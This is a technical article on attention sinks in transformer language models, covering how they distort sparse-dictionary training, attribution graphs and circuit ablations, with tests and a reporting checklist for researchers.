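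On short prompts, subtracting the mean can distort ordinary tokens. With 16 tokens, the sink alone raises the mean of that coordinate to about 188, so subtracting the mean shifts every ordinary token by more than its original length. Analysts who centre the data should exclude the sinks when computing the mean.

### Long vectors and the competition between features

Long vectors also affect which features become active. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, point out that the usual encoder score is an inner product, so it scales with the input's length and also depends on its direction. The model itself, however, responds mostly to direction. When they swapped the directions of random pairs of tokens, the model's predictions changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths.

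In the illustration, a feature with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to an ordinary vector scores 50, while a feature with a similarity of only 0.02 to the sink scores 60. In 4,096 dimensions, about one random direction in ten has a similarity that high, so around 6,500 of the 65,536 features in a new dictionary would outscore the well-matched one. Under BatchTopK, these features could all take places from other tokens in the batch, even if the average budget is 80 features per token.

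Naihin and Stambler replace the score with

$$s_i(x) = e^b\,\|x_c\|^a\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i}, \qquad x_c = x - b_{\text{dec}}$$

The parameter *a* is learned in training and determines how much a vector's length affects the score. With *a* = 1 the score is an ordinary inner product up to a constant factor, and with *a* = 0 length has no effect. In Qwen3-8B, a single *a* shared by all features settled at about 0.26. At that value, a vector 30 times as long gets only 2.4 times the score.

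| Measure on Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | Inner product | Shared *a* | Separate *a* for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Accuracy when one feature must identify a concept | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Variance explained, longest quarter of vectors | −184 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The improvement in identifying concepts is large and held for seven of eight tasks, all except sentiment. A language model judged about 20% of features interpretable in each of the three versions. Features that only the inner-product dictionary learned fired 22 times as often on the longest quarter of vectors as on the shortest quarter, which supports the claim that many of them respond to length.

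The abstract of *Size Doesn't Matter* on the conference website attributes the problem to BatchTopK, while the full paper attributes it to the score itself. The new score also helped by 5 to 7 percentage points under TopK, where each token has its own budget. For a single token, length multiplies all the inner products equally and can change their order only through the biases, so it makes sense that the gain is smaller under TopK.

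The score of −184 is not directly comparable with 0.770, because the two must cover different tokens or average them in different ways. Naihin and Stambler report that the inner-product dictionary's reconstructions of the longest quarter of the inputs were 9.5 times as long as the inputs themselves, so the squared error is at least 8.5², or 72, times the input's squared length. If this held throughout that quarter, the score over all tokens would be below −17, not 0.770.

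A quarter of all tokens is also a much larger group than the sinks. With one sink in every 1,024 tokens, sinks make up 0.4% of that quarter, although they could still cause a large part of its squared error. The results are good evidence that long vectors distort feature selection, but they don't show how much of the distortion comes from sinks. Cosine scoring doesn't change the squared-error loss, so a sink with a long vector can still dominate it.

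### Training text and special tokens

Public dictionaries differ in the text they use, which affects how often a first position appears. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Block* that large releases such as Gemma Scope (for Google's Gemma models) and Llama Scope (for Meta's Llama models) use block training, which packs documents into equal blocks, as in the training of the language models. Each block has one first position.

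The table compares this format with two research setups.

| Setup | Training text | First positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, as Li and colleagues describe them | Joined documents in equal blocks | One per block |
| Li and colleagues | One dialogue at a time, with chat markers | One per dialogue |
| Dooms and Wilhelm | Contexts of 256 tokens | One BOS token per prompt |

Training code can discard the first position after computing the activations, so the block format alone does not show whether a release kept that position. The evaluation code can apply a different rule. Before comparing published scores, an analyst should check the release's code and configuration for both rules.

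Running the dictionary on the BOS token is a quick way to test whether training included that token. If it did, the same vector appeared many times in the training data, and the dictionary should reconstruct it almost perfectly. A very large error suggests that training left the token out or rarely included it.

Li and colleagues propose Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST) for models tuned to follow instructions. FAST puts each dialogue in the model's own chat format and processes it separately, so tokens can't attend to an unrelated document. They trained dictionaries for seven Llama and Qwen models with a modified version of SAELens, an open-source training library. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 21.1% of FAST's features were high quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two versions of block training.

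In Li and colleagues' main comparison, FAST also reduced the logarithm of the mean squared error from 5.20 to 0.65. If the logarithm is natural, the error fell by a factor of about 95. They attribute the improvement to removing unrelated context, but better reconstruction of sinks could also contribute. Their error measure doesn't divide by vector length, so a few badly reconstructed sinks could account for most of the error. FAST also trains on more first positions when dialogues are short. In the illustration, the sink accounts for 31% of the squared length in a block of 2,048 tokens but 64% in a dialogue of 500.

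An analyst could separate these explanations by comparing the methods with sink positions excluded from the error. Li and colleagues compute a separate error for special tokens, which helps, but a special token in the middle of a dialogue isn't necessarily a sink.

They also report that changing the activations of special tokens through the dictionary can improve the model's generated text. This is a good reason to keep at least some special tokens in a chat model's training data. A marker that opens the assistant's reply can attend to the whole question, so unlike a fixed BOS token, it can carry information about the prompt.

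### Applying a dictionary to a sink it never saw

Leaving the sink out of training is reasonable if the analyst also leaves it out when using the dictionary. But software often applies a dictionary to every position, and the result at a sink excluded from training depends on how the dictionary selects features.

A dictionary with random directions gives a rough idea of how the sink can activate too many features. Suppose the dictionary has 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, and activates a feature when its score exceeds 10. On ordinary vectors of length 100, chance similarities produce scores of about 1.6, so almost no features activate. On the much longer sink vector, they produce scores of about 47, and around 27,000 features activate. The contributions of these features add up to a vector about eight times as long as the sink vector.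 Naihin and Stambler measured an overshoot of similar size on long vectors, although the features of a trained dictionary are far from random.

If the dictionary instead keeps only the 80 largest activations, the reconstruction of the sink's vector is too short. It recovers only about a fifth of the vector along the correct direction, and most of the reconstruction points in other directions.

A bad reconstruction at the first token can ruin an otherwise good score. The next table assumes a text of 1,024 tokens and a dictionary that explains 90% of the squared length at all tokens except the first.

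| Reconstruction at the sink | Share explained, all tokens |
|---|---|
| Left out of the evaluation | 0.90 |
| Perfect | 0.95 |
| A vector of zeros | 0.48 |
| Correct direction, eight times too long | −22 |

Researchers often test a dictionary by replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction and measuring the rise in prediction loss. If the reconstructed vector at the sink position is merely too long, normalisation removes most of the harm, but a vector in the wrong direction can produce a different key, and heads throughout the later layers may then lose their sink. The loss would rise because of that one position, even if the dictionary works well on the text. Keeping the original vector at every position that training excluded avoids this.

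Unfamiliar sinks also make features hard to interpret. Analysts usually label a feature by reading the texts where it is most active. In the earlier illustration, a feature scores 50 on an ordinary word that it matches well and 60 on a sink that it matches only by chance, so its top examples would all be BOS tokens. Excluding the sink from these examples is safe if the dictionary never trained on it, because the activations there have no learned meaning.

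### What an attribution graph leaves out

Attribution graphs connect features from different layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build them with cross-layer transcoders, dictionaries whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The training loss sums the squared reconstruction errors over layers. In the layer that creates the massive activations, the sink's feed-forward output has an extremely large norm, so the error at that one layer and position can dominate the total.

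The sparsity penalty in *Circuit Tracing* is small for a dedicated sink feature because it applies the tanh function, which levels off for large inputs, to each activation. An activation of 3,000 therefore adds hardly more to the penalty than one that already lies on the flat part of the curve. If the penalty were on the sum of activations, an activation of 3,000 would add 30 times as much as an activation of 100.

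The graph for a prompt has four kinds of node: active features, token embeddings, reconstruction errors and possible next tokens. To make the effects between features linear, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum of all linear routes from the source to the target, including those through attention heads. The error nodes contain what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Adding these errors back preserves the original feed-forward outputs, as Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also explains, so the graph's outputs match the model's exactly on that prompt.

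With frozen attention, a graph can show what a head copied but not why it stopped attending to the sink. In the example with 100 keys, the strong match has a weight of 0.86 and the sink 0.12. The graph includes an edge from a feature at the matching token, scaled by 0.86. But a feature at the query may have raised the match's score from 3 to 8, and so its weight from 0.04 to 0.86. The graph has no edge for this effect, although without the query feature the head would have copied almost nothing from the match.

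Ameisen and colleagues give an example where this may have happened. Their model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but showed hardly any influence from "National". They suggest that "National" mainly affected where heads attended, which the graph doesn't explain.

Query-key attribution partly fills this gap by explaining the attention scores. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that list the query and key features that contributed most alongside attention features.

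Frozen normalisation also makes the graph unreliable for predicting what happens when an analyst deletes the feature that produces the sink's massive activation. The graph keeps dividing by the old, very large factor, so the rest of the vector stays small. In the real model, the factor would shrink, as it does when an analyst zeroes the massive activations, and the sink's key and many heads' attention weights would change. Intervening on the real model is therefore especially important for features at the sink. For features in general, Ameisen and colleagues found that such interventions mostly agreed with their graphs.

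The features and errors at a fixed BOS token have the same values in every prompt, so only their outgoing edges in these graphs can change. If the edges from the BOS position to a given feature shrink between two prompts, the heads on those routes may be attending less to the sink. A change in the target's normalisation factor could also shrink these edges, so the analyst should check the attention weights directly.

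### Checking the first position in circuit-tracer

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that computes these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. They state that the edges depend on the frozen attention pattern, so the graphs often miss features that affect attention. They also warn that a graph can miss important mechanisms when much of its influence starts at error nodes. A transcoder that reconstructs the sink poorly would produce such nodes at the first position, with edges to every later position that attends to it.

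How the library treats the first position therefore matters for reading its graphs. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* lists command-line options for the number of output tokens, the number of feature nodes and the amount of pruning, but none for keeping or dropping the first position. Version 0.5.0 of the package also comes from a different repository than the one linked in the library's paper, so an analyst should record the exact version.

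By default, a graph can have at most 7,500 feature nodes. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs have on the order of a hundred active features per position, so a short prompt stays well below that limit. A dictionary that activates thousands of features at an unfamiliar sink could exceed the limit at that position alone. Dropping the features there would avoid the problem but also remove the sink's contribution.

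An analyst can find out which treatment applies by running one prompt:

1. Print the tokens, since the library's default backend is built on TransformerLens and may add a BOS token.
2. Get the transcoder activations directly from the model and count the active features at position zero.
3. Save the graph before pruning and count the feature nodes and error nodes at the same position.

If the model has active features at the first token but the graph has none, the attribution step dropped them. If neither has any, either the transcoder is inactive at the sink or the library set its activations to zero earlier. Running the transcoder by hand on the saved residual stream distinguishes these two cases. Error nodes need a separate check, because the software could drop the features and keep the errors, or the reverse.

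Adding up a feature's incoming edges can also show whether the graph is missing nodes. In a complete graph, they sum to the feature's activation before the threshold, minus any constant biases that have no node. Suppose this activation is 12, the biases contribute 1, and the edges in the unpruned graph add up to 8. The missing 3 must come from nodes the graph left out. If the gap is largest for features at positions where heads attend strongly to the BOS token, the missing nodes are probably at the sink.

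## Testing what an exclusion has hidden

A gap in a feature's incoming edges can show that a graph has lost something at the sink, but not whether the loss changes the explanation. The six steps below test whether it does, for any circuit found with sink positions excluded. Analysts can run them on their own circuits, and reviewers can run them if they have the code and prompts.

| Step | Result that would overturn the circuit |
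|---|---|
| 1. State exactly what the analysis left out | The rule removed a position that the task uses, or left a sink in by mistake |
| 2. Rerun with the positions restored | The important components change more than they do between two samples of prompts |
| 3. Swap only the sink weight between runs | The swap reproduces much of an effect that the circuit attributes to what the head copies |
| 4. Swap only the content between runs | The swap reproduces little of that effect |
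| 5. Change the first token | The behaviour survives, but ablating the circuit no longer removes it |
| 6. Repeat on inputs where the sink weakens | The same components turn out to do something else |

Step 2 tests the list of components. Steps 3 and 4 test the description of what a head does, and the last two steps test how widely the circuit applies.

### Stating the exclusion and restoring the positions

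"We excluded the first token" could mean that the analyst hid its column in a plot, skipped it when patching, dropped its nodes from a graph or masked it in every head. Of these, only masking changes what the model computes. The analyst should state which positions were excluded, at what stage of the analysis and, for an intervention, what values replaced the originals.

Position numbers can also be wrong. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports an off-by-one error in the code of Attention Tracker, a tool that uses attention to detect instructions hidden in a prompt's data. The chat template already contained a BOS token and the tokenizer added another, so the code measured attention to the wrong spans. In such a prompt, dropping position zero leaves in the second BOS token, which is also a sink.

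*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) finds further sinks at later tokens. In Deepseek-14b, the token "1" made up 17.95% of them. In an arithmetic prompt, that token could be both a sink and part of the problem, so it is unclear whether to keep or exclude it. The paper also gives a way to test such a position. Replacing the hidden vector of a token that would become a sink with the average vector of non-sink tokens, in an early layer, often stopped the sink from forming. If the behaviour persists after this replacement, it probably depends on neither the sink nor the token's own content.

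A circuit's score also depends on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) rescored a published circuit for the task with Mary and John. The score changed when the ablation removed edges instead of whole components, and when it used activations from other prompts instead of averages. The number of prompts used to compute the averages also affected the score. Ablating at every token position, not just at those the circuit specifies, consistently lowered it. A score computed without ablating the first position is therefore not comparable with one computed by ablating every position.

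The rerun should put the excluded position back and change nothing else. Some difference in the results is normal, so the analyst should compare it with the difference between two samples of prompts, a baseline that Haklay and colleagues computed for their lists of edges. In patching, a BOS token shared by the clean and corrupted prompts has the same activations in both, so patching it will still show no effect. The rerun must therefore also include the queries and attention weights through which the sink acts.

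Restoring the BOS token can change the explanation even if the list of components stays the same. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) constructs an induction circuit in which attention to the BOS token acts as a pseudo-count, a number of imaginary earlier observations that keeps predictions from becoming certain too soon. Suppose a language has ten tokens, and [A] has occurred twice, followed by [B] both times. The head weights these matches equally and gives the BOS token as much weight as two matches. If the BOS token contributes equal probability to all ten tokens, the prediction for [B] is (2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.55. After eight matches, it rises to (8 + 0.2)/10 = 0.82.

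An analyst who left out the BOS column would conclude that the head predicts [B] with certainty in both cases. The circuit is a theoretical construction that shows what a sink can do, but released models may not work this way.

### Swapping the sink weight and the content

The third and fourth steps use the decomposition of a head's output into a sink part and a content part. If the sink vector is zero, the output is $(1-a)\,c$, where *a* is the sink weight and *c* is the content from the other positions. Suppose *c* is a single number, with $a = 0.55$ and $c = 2$ in the clean run, and $a = 0.95$ and $c = 1$ in the corrupted run. The analyst starts from the corrupted run and replaces one quantity at a time with its clean value.

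| Sink weight | Content | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted (0.95) | Corrupted (1) | 0.05 |
| Clean (0.55) | Corrupted (1) | 0.45 |
| Corrupted (0.95) | Clean (2) | 0.10 |
| Clean (0.55) | Clean (2) | 0.90 |

The two runs differ by 0.85. The clean sink weight alone adds 0.40 and the clean content alone adds 0.05. The remaining 0.40 is an interaction, which appears only when both change. Writing $g = 1-a$, with a prime for the clean run, the same split is

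$$g'c' - gc = (g'-g)\,c + g\,(c'-c) + (g'-g)(c'-c)$$

An analysis that dropped the sink column and renormalized the rest would show the head's output doubling, from 1 to 2, entirely because of its content. The real output rises eighteenfold, and the change in content alone accounts for little of that. The analyst would look for whatever changed the content and miss the component that lowered the sink weight from 0.95 to 0.55. If the analyst had described this head as one that copies a name, the swap would show that the description is incomplete, because the head also works as a switch.

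The measured effects depend on the direction of the swap. Starting from the clean run, corrupting the weight lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.10 (a loss of 0.80), and corrupting the content lowers it to 0.45 (a loss of 0.45). These losses add up to 1.25 because each includes the interaction between weight and content. I would report both directions, since either alone can make the content look more or less important than it is.

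In a real head, *c* is a vector. To swap the sink weight, the analyst puts the clean weight into the corrupted attention row and multiplies every other weight in the row by $(1-a')/(1-a)$, which is 9 in the example, so that the other tokens keep their relative weights. To swap the content, the analyst keeps the corrupted sink weight and inserts the clean *c*. After each swap, the analyst runs the rest of the model and measures the usual metric on its output. Later layers are nonlinear, so the effects on that metric need not follow the arithmetic of the head's output. If the sink vector *b* is not zero, swapping the weight also changes how much of *b* the head writes. At a delimiter sink, *b* itself can differ between the runs and needs a separate swap.

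Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, give a bound that helps to decide whether *b* is small enough to ignore. If a head gives the sink a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no position's vector is longer than *V*, then

$$\|b\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

For example, with a sink weight of at least 0.95, an output no longer than 0.1 and vectors no longer than 5, the sink vector can't be longer than 0.37.

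In vision transformers, they also intervened separately on the sink's value vector and on the attention to it. In DINOv2-G, a large model, they found two kinds of sink that look the same in an attention plot. No-op sinks had value vectors less than 0.2 times the baseline length. Broadcast sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, so a head added nearly the same vector at every position that attended to them.

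Setting a no-op sink's value to zero hardly changed the final image representations, but removing the attention to it did. For such a sink, an analyst can leave out the value but not the attention weight. Removing a broadcast sink's value had a larger effect, although another sink's value was a much better replacement than an ordinary token's. The vector these sinks share could be constant or could describe the image, so the analyst still has to compare it across inputs.

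### Changing the first token and weakening the sink

Changing the first token leaves the sink in place in GPT-2, but in Mistral-7B, replacing the BOS token with another token removes most of the sink. The analyst should therefore remeasure the sink after each change, before interpreting its effect on the circuit.

Placing a special token later in the text can move the sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) replaced one token with an end-of-sequence token in otherwise identical text. The inserted token became the strongest sink in 88 to 95% of evaluations of a standard model and 71 to 99% of evaluations of a model with output gates. Even then, the gradient at the first position's value remained unusually large, amplified 24 to 29 times in the standard model. A low attention weight therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped depending on a position.

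Training texts also influence where the sink forms. In *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), models trained with a fixed mask token always at the second position used that token as a sink. When the fixed token was about 16 or more positions from the start, the first token was the sink instead. A model trained with a short fixed header might therefore have its sink inside the header.

For the last step, the analyst needs inputs that weaken the sink. Sequences of one repeated token do this in many models, but they are so unlike ordinary text that a circuit could fail on them for other reasons. Kiya and colleagues provide a better comparison by changing only one token in such a sequence. With 64 identical tokens and no BOS token, no head in any of their five models met the criterion for a sink at the first position. Putting one different token among the first three positions raised the share of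 heads that did to 68–80% in Llama-2-7B and 42–55% in Qwen2-7B. This comparison doesn't work in Mistral, where the share reached only 7–16%, or in Pythia-1B, where it stayed below 1%.

### The repeated-token case

When asked to repeat a word many times, some models start producing unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, by Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, traces this failure to the mechanism that creates the first-token sink.

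In LLaMA-2, the first attention layer marks the first token. In its heads, the query and key of the same token are almost at right angles, so each token attends more to other tokens than to itself. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, which makes its output so different from those of later tokens that a single neuron in the next feed-forward block perfectly separates first tokens from later ones. A neuron here is one coordinate of the block's intermediate vector, with its own direction for writing to the residual stream.

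A few neurons in a slightly later feed-forward block respond to the mark and make the vector very long. To find them, Yona and colleagues ranked neurons by the length of their output vectors at the BOS token, set the top candidates to zero, and kept those whose removal clearly shortened the long vectors. The table lists these neurons and the number of repeats needed to create a sink, with layers counted from 0.

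| Model | Layer | Sink neurons | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 2 | 7003 | 450 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1 | 7890, 10411 | 1,000 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 198, 2427 | 4,000 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 1 | 7310, 8572 | 1,200 |

Repeated tokens trigger the same neurons because an average of identical values equals the value itself. Suppose *k* other tokens come first, followed by *n* copies of a token with value *v*. If the last copy gives the earlier tokens a total weight of *p*, its attention output differs from that of a lone token by at most $2rp$, where *r* is the length of the longest value. The weight *p* shrinks as the text grows, which gives the bound

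$$2rp \le \frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

The constant $\delta$ depends on how much the attention scores can differ. The bound halves when the number of copies doubles. For a whole model, the paper proves that the last copy's representation approaches the representation of the same token alone in a text.

The constant $e^{\delta}$ may explain why the effect takes hundreds of repeats. If the BOS token has a score of 6 and every copy has a score of 0, as in the earlier example, the BOS token still has half the weight after 403 copies and a tenth after about 3,600. In Kiya and colleagues' sequences of one repeated token with no BOS token, *p* is zero from the start, which would explain why 64 copies were enough in Llama-3.2-3B.

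Yona and colleagues tested both stages of the mechanism. They compared the first attention layer's output for a lone token with its output for the same token after a BOS token, a short prefix and as many as 500 copies. The two outputs became similar after relatively few copies. They also fed 1,200 copies of each of six tokens to LLaMA-2 and set the sink neurons to zero, which shortened the vectors at both the BOS token and the copies. This ablation is good evidence that the two kinds of sink share these neurons. But some tokens, such as "dust", did not create sinks when repeated, and only LLaMA-2 showed the first-layer behaviour among the models they studied.

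The patch for LLaMA-2 changes only neuron 7890. It copies the neuron's activation at the second token, which is normally not a sink, to every later position in the prompt, and uses the same value when the model generates text. The BOS token keeps its own activation and so remains a sink. In the published examples, the patched model no longer breaks down on repeated words. LLaMA-2's scores on five benchmarks changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 points, but the equivalent patch lowered all five of Mistral's scores, by 0.48 to 1.11 points. The patch should fail on a prompt with two BOS tokens, because the second token would then be a sink and the patch would copy its activation to every later position.

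An analysis that always drops position zero would miss this explanation. On ordinary text, the sink neurons are strongly active mainly at the first token, so they would seem to have no function. On a long repetition, they would become active at many later positions, and the analyst would probably label them repetition detectors. Only a comparison with the first token shows that the model is processing the copies as if they were first tokens. An analyst who missed this might try to fix the problem by setting the neurons to zero everywhere, which would also remove the genuine sink. Dropping every position with a long vector is no better, because it discards the repeated tokens themselves.

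### Which exclusions are harmless

Leaving a sink out of a plot or a list of nodes is harmless under the following conditions:

- The model still computes with the sink in place.
- The sink has the same key and value in every prompt compared, as a fixed BOS token does.
- Swapping the sink weight between the runs hardly changes the metric, at every query position the circuit uses.
- No other sink takes over the same function in the prompts under study.

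The third condition may fail for heads such as the consolidation heads in Ye and colleagues' addition circuit, which attend to the BOS token from the position where the model answers.

Masking the sink, or renormalizing without it, changes the conclusion whenever the sink weight differs between the runs. Showing that some sink heads can be safely removed also doesn't justify removing the sink token itself. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may need its BOS token even if many of the heads that attend to it are expendable.

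*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* shows how to test an exclusion. Its method made its largest errors at boundary tokens, and local sinks were an obvious possible cause. The paper excluded the structural tokens in one experiment and held outlier coordinates fixed in another, but neither the tokens nor the coordinates explained the errors. These experiments provide much stronger evidence than dropping the tokens at the start and assuming they didn't matter.

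### What a paper should report

- The tokens of at least one full prompt as the model received them, including the BOS token, chat markers and padding.
- The software version and the settings for loading the model, since these can change the measured sink vector.
- Every sink found in the prompts, with the metric, threshold, text length and range of queries used to find it.
- Sink weights and the largest activations as separate measurements. Rizwan and colleagues cite a gate that reduced the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 while the first token still received 29.7% of the attention.
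- The positions left out at each stage, including dictionary training, and whether the model still computed with them.
- For ablations, the replacement values, the positions ablated, and the number and kind of prompts behind any average.
- The sink weight of each head in the circuit, in both runs, at the query positions that matter for the task.
- The change in the metric after swapping the sink weight and the content, in both directions.
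- The circuit and its score with the sink positions restored, with a different first token, and on inputs where the sink is weak.
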